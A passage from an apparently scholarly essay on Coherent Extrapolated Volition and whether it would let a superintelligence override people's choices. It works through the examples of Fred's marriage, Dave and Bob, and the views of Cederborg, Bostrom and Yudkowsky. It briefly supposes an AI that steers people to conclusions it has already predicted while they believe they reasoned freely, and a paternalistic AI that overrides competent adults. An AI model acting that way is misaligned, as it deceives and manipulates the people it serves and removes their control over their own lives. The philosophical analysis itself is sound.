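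CEV as Yudkowsky first described it would do better here, because it takes into account how strongly people feel, and the 49% would feel very strongly. But comparing how strongly different people feel requires a common scale, and Cederborg shows that a reasonable-looking scale can give very bad results. One method stretches or shrinks each person's preferences until they all have the same variance, then adds them up. Bob wants only one outcome and regards all others as equally worthless, so his preferences hardly vary across the possible outcomes, and the method magnifies them enormously.

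Suppose there are 10²² possible outcomes. Before rescaling, Bob scores one of them 1 and the rest 0, which gives a standard deviation of about 10⁻¹¹. Someone who scores half the outcomes 1 and half 0 has a standard deviation of 0.5. Once both sets of scores are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the gap between Bob's best and worst outcomes is about 10¹¹, while the other person's is 2. Bob therefore outweighs about 50 billion such people, whatever his one outcome is. Counting strong preferences for more is not yet a safeguard, though this example doesn't prove that every scale fails.

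### Preferences about Steve

Cederborg argues that these failures share a cause, which is that a person, whom Cederborg calls Steve, has no meaningful influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. Billions of other people determine those preferences, as they do everything else. The 2023 post proposes that the AI take a preference about Steve into account only if the preference expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone else.

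The rule would exclude the fanatics' preferences, at least if they simply want heretics to suffer. It would protect Fred much less. People who want to stop his marriage because they think it will make him miserable are concerned for his well-being, so the rule would count their paternalistic preferences whether he approves or not. Even the fanatics' preferences might count if they believed that punishment saved souls. To protect self-determination, the rule would have to drop the exception for well-being, at least for competent adults, and rely on what Steve actually approves of. It would also need a workable account of which preferences are *about* him, since a preference for banning private property is about everyone.

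Cederborg argues that no AI can do what a group wants and also give each member a say over preferences about that member. In the 2025 example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop being someone who likes it, and feels as strongly about it as he does. The AI could alter him without side effects, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that carries out the group's will alters Dave, which an AI that gives him a say over preferences about himself would not do.

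The example is artificial, since real people care about autonomy, and a defender of CEV will hope that the majority would leave Dave alone for that reason. But it isolates the question of authority. Everyone else's agreement seems to give them no right to change what Dave enjoys, and adding more people or making them wiser doesn't change that. If CEV spares him, that is because other people's extrapolated selves happen to want it to.

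Cederborg also makes a point relevant to the argument with Rovner. A person has wishes before anyone extrapolates them and can object to a bad extrapolation, but humanity has no single will until someone chooses a rule for resolving its disagreements, and different rules produce very different wills. One commenter on the post overstates this by concluding that whoever chooses the rule is really aligning the AI to their own values. A rule can produce results that the person who chose it didn't expect or want. Still, the need to choose a rule makes it harder to separate letting humanity decide from letting the programmers decide.

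Seth Herd, another commenter, questions the urgency of the problem. He thinks that developers will first build AI that follows instructions, and that researchers should therefore study that goal before CEV. Cederborg answers that in Arbital's account a more limited AI already comes before CEV, so building one would postpone the problem without removing it.

Another proposal is to allow only changes that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg objects that in a population of billions, at least one person will consider any AI that fails to punish heretics worse than no AI, and at least one heretic will refuse to be punished. No option would then satisfy everyone. A commenter replies with an example in which nine heretics and one fanatic can share twenty new cakes. The fanatic likes cake but resents every slice that goes to a heretic. If the fanatic gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, all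 ten are better off. The commenter also doubts that such hatred would survive extrapolation, and puts the chance that no acceptable option exists at about 20%.

The cake example works because the fanatic will take a bribe. Cederborg's argument requires only one person who would refuse, since that person could prevent the AI from acting if everyone had a veto over everything. Rovner's narrower demand avoids this problem because it lets the heretic veto his own punishment but doesn't let the fanatic veto the heretic's escape.

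### Constraints that no vote can remove

*Position*, published in June 2026, proposes limits that even humanity's extrapolated wishes may not override. The AI should try to be competent within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which it doesn't weigh against good results. If it can't help without breaking a constraint, it should refuse.

Yudkowsky's argument against a Bill of Rights applies here, since the developers would be choosing the constraints and might choose badly. *Position* partially answers this objection. It admits that its constraints come from a particular tradition, but argues that each can be tested without relying on what people prefer. For example, accuracy can be tested against the facts, and honesty against what the AI believes. The paper also points out that CEV already relies on accuracy and competence, because an AI needs both to work out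 what people would want if they "knew more". Requiring those two therefore adds little to CEV. Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against honesty and lawfulness, which CEV doesn't already require.

These constraints would give a minority some protection. The AI couldn't lie to Dave about what it was doing, or persuade him with claims it believed to be false. But the constraints govern how the AI behaves without determining who has authority over whom. *Position* defines the rule of law as predictable and impersonal rules, and says explicitly that this doesn't make every statute just. An honest AI could still change Dave after telling him that a properly made law required it.

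Protecting Dave would take a different constraint, one that reserved certain decisions for the person whose life they concern. By the paper's own test, that looks like a value with no external benchmark, and *Position* says that such values have to be aggregated from what people prefer, which would let the majority decide Dave's case again. To avoid this, developers would have to defend the constraint as a moral commitment and accept Yudkowsky's warning that they might have got it wrong. They could reduce that risk by limiting the constraint to a competent adult's refusal to be altered and leaving infants, dementia and harm to others for humanity to settle. They could also let people revise it later, but if a majority could do so without Dave's agreement, he could lose his protection.

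## An idealized humanity that wants people to run their own lives

The main reply to the paternalism objection is that CEV would already take into account that people value liberty and want to make their own choices. If they would still want this after learning more and reasoning better, an accurate extrapolation will include it, and the AI will hold back where people would hate interference.

Yudkowsky wanted from the start to avoid futures like the one in *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from pain and distress without preserving their liberty. An AI given a short list of moral principles could produce a similar future if its programmers left liberty off the list. CEV would instead draw on everything people care about, including self-reliance and even "naughtiness".

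The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops the reply in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a superintelligence that constantly watches over people and manages every detail of their affairs. Even if it were perfectly benevolent and free of the arrogance of human meddlers, people might resent their loss of autonomy. They might prefer to shape their own lives as they go, even if they sometimes make mistakes, with the superintelligence ready to step in if things go catastrophically wrong.

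Bostrom points out that CEV could let people run their own lives, because it is only an initial dynamic. If extrapolated humanity wanted a democratic world government, the AI could help set one up and otherwise stay invisible. If it wanted each person to have resources to use as they pleased, the AI could work in the background like a law of nature, preventing theft and assault. The AI could also shut itself down. But if extrapolated humanity wanted a paternalistic AI, CEV would build one and "hand it the reins". So Bostrom shows only that CEV could leave people in charge of their lives.

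Disagreement also gives people some protection, since the AI is supposed to stay out of matters on which extrapolated volitions don't agree. In Bostrom's example, people have different favourite dishes but agree that food shouldn't be toxic, so the AI prevents food poisoning and leaves the cooking to them. Arbital's example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to let them "pick their own damn pizza toppings" and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

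This works for pizza because hardly anyone cares what other people put on theirs, but many people do care whom others marry, how they worship and how they raise their children. If their idealized selves agreed about these things, the AI would no longer have this reason not to interfere.

### Yudkowsky's guesses about what people would want

Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to "apply emergency first aid to human civilization" without doing humanity's work or deciding its future. He also thinks the AI should choose a few universal background rules instead of optimizing every detail of individual lives. These rules would be like laws of nature rather than legal regulations. Under the current rules, people age, weaken and die, which he would like to change. The new rules should be few and clear enough for people to learn them all and use them to predict and shape their world.

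Yudkowsky would also give an extrapolated "no" more weight than a "yes", as in the cheesecake example. This makes it harder for distant idealized selves to push people into lives they can't understand, but easier for them to forbid things, which can also be paternalistic. The AI might stop someone from destroying their own cheesecake. Yudkowsky would require less agreement the narrower the outcome the AI is trying to prevent. Since one man's marriage is a very narrow outcome, the AI would need less agreement to stop Fred's wedding to Susie than to choose him another wife.

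*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* describes much of Yudkowsky's essay as backing away from the idea's scary implications by adding caution. Yudkowsky then removed some of that caution by taking both the background rules and the weighting out of the initial dynamic. He reasoned that the rules were guesses and that each one added a chance of error. They would also be harder to remove later than to add, and a decent extrapolation should produce them anyway if people want them. This is sensible engineering, but it means people get these protections only if the extrapolation shows that humanity wants them.

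Yudkowsky also predicts a switch to direct voting "when people are grown enough to handle it". He thinks this would be a bad idea at present because people's decisions conflict with their volitions. Once people know enough and are wise enough for the two to match reasonably well, their votes could settle things. This is an odd condition to put on a vote, since parents don't make their children's adulthood depend on whether the children choose what wiser versions of themselves would choose. People would have some room to vote unwisely, because the match needn't be perfect, but they would have the least say where their decisions and volitions differ most.

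Samantha Atkins, another of Yudkowsky's correspondents, asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. She argued that the AI, whatever anyone called it, would be an alien "gift" that fixed what humanity could not. Yudkowsky answered that CEV would be a place to live for a while, giving humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He added that the programmers and the Singularity Institute's donors were human and intended the problems to be fixed, so he would call this humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level".

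The first half of this answer is better than the second. If people are about to destroy themselves, they need to survive before they can improve. But Atkins asked whether humanity would be doing the work, and the good intentions of a few programmers and donors don't make it humanity's work. Yudkowsky also concedes that responsibility for particular choices within a CEV would be hard to trace, since perhaps no human intended them. *Positive Alignment* raises the question of who is owed accountability when a system designed to promote human flourishing fails. Under CEV it is also hard to say who would owe it, because the people whose wishes the AI followed would be hypothetical.

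### When help makes choices pointless

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky looks more closely at what people might dislike about being helped. He imagines an AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000, predicts that you will make $999,750 if left alone, and gives you $250. On one view, you made 99.975% of the money yourself. On another, your efforts made no difference, because the AI would have given you the full million if it had predicted that you would do nothing. Now suppose the AI instead gives you $1,000,000 as a general policy, and you earn $999,750 on top of that. It has given you 4,000 times as much, but on the second view it has interfered less.

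Let *x* be what you earn by your own efforts. The final amounts are:

- with the AI that tops up your income: the larger of *x* and 1,000,000;
- with the AI that gives a flat grant: *x* + 1,000,000.

With the first AI, earning more makes you no richer until you pass a million, whereas with the second, every dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. The size of an AI's gift doesn't show how it would have responded if you had acted differently, which is what matters.

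Yudkowsky concludes that people have a wish "not to be optimized too hard by an outside agent", and that an AI should respect this wish even though it concerns the AI's decision-making as well as the outcomes. His suggested solution is again a world with stable, understandable rules. Gravity doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, so people who want to fly learn how it works and use it instead of praying to it. He doesn't think the wish applies to everything. For example, he wouldn't mind whether he or an AI cured cancer.

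The same test applies to an AI that appears to leave Fred alone. Suppose it lets him marry Susie because it predicts the marriage will turn out well enough, but would have stopped the wedding otherwise. Like the person with the $250, Fred makes a choice, but he could not have made one that the AI considered bad enough to prevent. To leave the decision to him, the AI would have to let him marry Susie even if it predicted an unhappy marriage.

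### Four possibilities for Fred's marriage

Idealized people could value autonomy without wanting present people to have it. Many adults value running their own lives but would overrule their sixteen-year-old selves if they could. A person's idealized self might see their present self the same way. People also resist control partly because those in control are often ignorant or selfish, and someone who knew that the AI was neither might object less to its control.

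Bostrom's example suggests that people would still mind being ruled to some extent, since his superintelligence has none of the usual faults and its rule remains unappealing. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a big AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", though much better than everyone dying. Teslo adds that many people in San Francisco consider handing control to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. None of this shows what idealized people would want, so both possibilities are worth considering.

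The table shows what the AI would do about Fred's marriage in each case, assuming his idealized self agrees with the rest of idealized humanity.

| | Idealized humanity wants people to choose for themselves | Idealized humanity wants the AI to choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Fred wants to choose for himself** | The AI leaves it to Fred, who marries Susie. | The AI stops the wedding over Fred's protests. |
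| **Fred wants the AI to choose for him** | The AI refuses, and Fred has to decide. | The AI chooses, as Fred asked. |

The reply succeeds when both Fred and idealized humanity want Fred to make the choice. He marries Susie, and the AI doesn't tell him its predictions unless he asks.

The objection stands when Fred wants to choose for himself but idealized humanity wants the AI to choose for him. The reply relied on idealized people to protect his freedom, and in this case they take it away. A defender can say that this case is unlikely, but can't say that Fred's wish to decide for himself would prevent it.

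Suppose Fred, tired after two failed marriages, asks the AI to find him a wife, and it refuses because idealized humanity wants people to do this for themselves. This is milder than stopping a wedding, since a friend could also decline to choose for him. But Fred could ask another friend, while the AI might be the only one able to do the job well. The stakes would be much higher if people begged for a cure and idealized humanity thought they should discover their own, because some would die for the sake of self-reliance they had never asked for. Yudkowsky's remark about cancer suggests that he wouldn't want this, but under CEV the extrapolation would determine which kinds of help people get.

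Delegating a decision is safe only if you can take it back. If Fred asks the AI to choose his wife and idealized humanity agrees, nobody's wishes are overridden at first. But Fred may meet the woman the AI has chosen and decide he would rather marry Susie. He then wants to make his own choice, while idealized humanity still wants the AI to make it, so he can lose Susie after all.

### Freedom by permission

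Even when Fred is allowed to marry Susie, it is only because idealized humanity approves of people choosing for themselves. If the extrapolation had produced a different result, he would have lost her. He is like a tenant whose landlord could evict him at any time but is too kind to do it.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) discusses a similar objection to letting experts decide what values an AI should follow. If your AI assistant won't let you buy meat because its ethical rules forbid it, you are subject to standards you don't hold, however good they are. If the experts then decide that people may choose their own food, you can buy the meat, but the experts still have the authority to decide whether you may. Idealized selves would have the same kind of authority under CEV.

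The argument is also circular. If idealized approval justifies running CEV, someone has to run at least the extrapolation to find out whether that approval exists. Yudkowsky says CEV has a built-in escape hatch, since the AI would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated volitions didn't want it to carry them out. He adds, "If we scream, the rules change." The programmers or a Last Judge could also stop the AI before its final launch. After that, the escape hatch would depend on the extrapolated volitions, and living people would have no separate way to use it. No one has consented to the first run, either. Yudkowsky accepts that a working procedure has to exist before humanity can express a view through it.

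The best answer to the paternalism objection is that anyone who controls the first superintelligence has to make a choice for other people. Bostrom notes that even abandoning the project would have enormous consequences for the world. Following people's present wishes isn't neutral either. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that this favours people who already have more and takes at face value the wishes of people who have learned to want only what they can get. For example, a woman who has never been allowed to study may not ask for a university place.

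This answer refutes the idea that the programmers could avoid imposing anything by giving up CEV. But some alternatives are still better than others because they leave people able to object and change course. The same paper argues that the useful comparison is between value judgments that people can see and contest and those that stay hidden under private control. By that standard, CEV does reasonably well if the programmers publish the procedure. It does worse once the AI is running, because Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to display its reasoning, which would make that reasoning hard to contest.

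### Preferences and limits

The reply treats autonomy as one of the things people want and has the AI weigh it against the others. Suppose the AI gives Fred's control over his marriage a weight of 10. It will then leave him alone if stopping the wedding would do 8 units of good, and step in if stopping it would do 12. Raising the weight to 1,000 would make interference rarer, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh it, and a superintelligence would be very good at finding large benefits.

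A *limit*, by contrast, rules out certain actions before the AI compares the rest. In one goal Bostrom describes, the AI considers only morally permissible actions and takes one that humanity's CEV would prefer. He worries that if morality permits only the best action, CEV would have nothing left to decide. A narrower limit would avoid this by letting the AI do whatever humanity's CEV preferred, except override a competent adult's refusal in a matter that was mainly their own. The AI would stay out of Fred's marriage however much good it could do by interfering, but could still stop him from killing Steve.

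Such a limit is different from an instruction to give people as many options as possible. An AI with that instruction might oppose Fred marrying anyone, because marriage closes off options.

If the programmers wrote the limit in, they would face Yudkowsky's argument against a Bill of Rights, but idealized humanity could adopt the limit instead. People weigh the reasons before they make a promise, then usually keep it without weighing them again. The AI could similarly weigh autonomy once, find that people want a firm rule, and treat that rule as binding from then on. If nobody could revoke the rule, Fred's freedom would no longer depend on anyone's continuing approval, and he would hold it much as citizens hold rights under a constitution written before they were born. That would answer much of the complaint about permission, but only if idealized humanity would want such a rule.

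### Letting people do the reflecting

Under CEV, an AI would predict what people would want after long reflection. Since at least 2010, critics have suggested that the AI could instead let people reflect and then ask them what they want, even if that took a thousand years.

The philosopher Will MacAskill has proposed a similar idea, the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity works out its values before committing to a future. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, recalls that in 2018 MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. By 2026, Torges's impression was that thinkers in the field took seriously that it might last only weeks or months, because AI would do so much of the intellectual work. Torges thinks this conflates two kinds of reflection. AI can greatly speed up learning, which means acquiring more accurate beliefs, but it "cannot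 speed up becoming", because people take time to change what they value.

This distinction helps explain what actual reflection adds to self-authorship. If Fred spends ten years growing out of his attraction to Susie, he changes through his own experiences and choices, and he could have stopped or gone another way. When he then says what he wants, nobody has to infer his consent. An AI that predicted his answer in a second would have the same information, but Fred would not have gone through the change or given the answer himself.

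The length of the process matters, though. After 10,000 years, Fred will be dead and his distant descendants will be answering, unless people live far longer than they do now. A reflection lasting a few months would include him, but might only give him time to learn. The process would have to last years or decades for living people to change by their own efforts.

A great many people could die during a wait that long. Bostrom estimates that 150,000 people die each day, or about 55 million a year. If an AI could prevent most of these deaths but waited for people to finish reflecting, some of them might reasonably wish afterward that it had started sooner. Someone might also build a dangerous AI in the meantime, and preventing that would mean restraining people who hadn't agreed to wait.

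Reflection can go wrong too. According to *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people who reflect without any structure tend to rehearse the reasons for what they already think, which can entrench their views. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes that AI could help by supplying facts and unfamiliar perspectives. The paper cites work by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that conversations with an AI could produce lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories. It also warns that people may rely too heavily on AI and give in to its suggestions. An AI that can persuade people to drop false beliefs might also be able to persuade them of other things. A superintelligence could lead everyone to the answer it had already predicted while they believed they had reached it themselves.

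These problems are a reason to combine actual reflection with some immediate help. The AI could prevent extinction and treat diseases for anyone who wanted treatment, while leaving people to work out the rest. This is close to Yudkowsky's emergency first aid and breathing space, except that under CEV the extrapolation would determine whether people got this arrangement. If a more limited AI came first, as Arbital recommends, it could provide the breathing space without extrapolating anyone's volition. People could then debate CEV and vote on whether to run it. Only those who voted for it would have actually consented to the first run.
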